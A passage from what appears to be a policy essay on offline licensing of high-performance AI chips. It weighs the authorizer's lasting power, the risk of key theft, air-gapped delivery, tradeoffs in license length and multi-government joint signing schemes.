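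The best argument against offline licensing is that it gives the authorizer lasting power over everyone who depends on the chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls the license signing key "the locus of governance authority". A company that buys chips from abroad would need renewals for as long as it used them, and a later government could refuse to renew or demand something in return. Petrie and colleagues accept that a license requirement for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". Buyers who fear this may choose a rival's chips, which would leave the authorizer with less control than before.

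Some of Reber's comparisons are less convincing for offline licenses. A car dealer with a remote control could apply the brake at any moment, but an authorizer cannot cut short a license that a chip has already loaded. Even an attacker who took over the authorizer's computers could not stop a chip with 30 days left on its license.

A stolen license key lets the thief run chips but not read anyone's data, unlike a stolen Clipper key, which would have exposed private messages. The Clipper chip is still a fair warning about building a government mechanism into hardware that is hard to correct. The licensing proposals cover high-performance data center chips, not every processor in a hospital scanner, but a hospital could still be affected if it relied on a data center for urgent work.

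Supporters' strongest argument for expiry is that it works even when a chip's location is unknown and its owner refuses to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues propose licensing if the risks from AI development come to justify it, or for dealings with less trusted actors. Some of these actors might otherwise get no chips. Petrie suggests that licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

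Tracking does not give an authorizer the same control. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for foreign cloud providers that fail to use its tracking tool, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Protecting lawful owners

The easiest objection to answer is that some systems are air-gapped, because a courier can bring them licenses on a physical drive. The owner still depends on the authorizer to sign the licenses and on the courier to deliver them in time.

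Backup keys protect owners if the authorizer loses its main signing key in a fire or an attack, but each copy is another target for thieves. Neither backup keys nor physical delivery helps an owner whom the authorizer has deliberately refused a license.

Longer licenses give a trusted owner more time to appeal against a refusal or find replacement chips. They also let a thief use a stolen chip for longer, but the danger depends on the number of chips as well as the length of the license. A hospital with 50 chips on one-year licenses could use at most 18,250 chip-days after the authorizer withdraws approval, while a cluster of 100,000 chips on one-day licenses could use 100,000. An authorizer can therefore give small, critical systems long licenses at fairly low risk, as long as nobody can easily gather chips from many such owners.

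Joint signing is the only one of these measures that limits a single government's power to refuse a license. If a license needs *k* signatures from a group of *n* authorizers, any *k* of them can approve it, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it.

| Signatures needed | Authorizers needed to block a license | Authorizers needed to approve one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

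Petrie and colleagues mention a version in which a license from any one of several governments is enough. No single government could then shut down another's chips, but each could license its own projects without limit. This version would work better against theft by private groups than in an agreement to restrain governments.

If two rival governments must both sign each license, either can stop the other's chips, but if one signature is enough, neither can restrain the other. Adding a third authorizer and requiring two of the three signatures would prevent any government from blocking or approving a license alone. The third authorizer would decide whenever the rivals disagree, however, so they would have to find one that both trust. Petrie advises against letting chipmakers decide on licenses, because fear of bad publicity might lead them to approve too many, but he thinks they could distribute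 licenses that regulators have approved.
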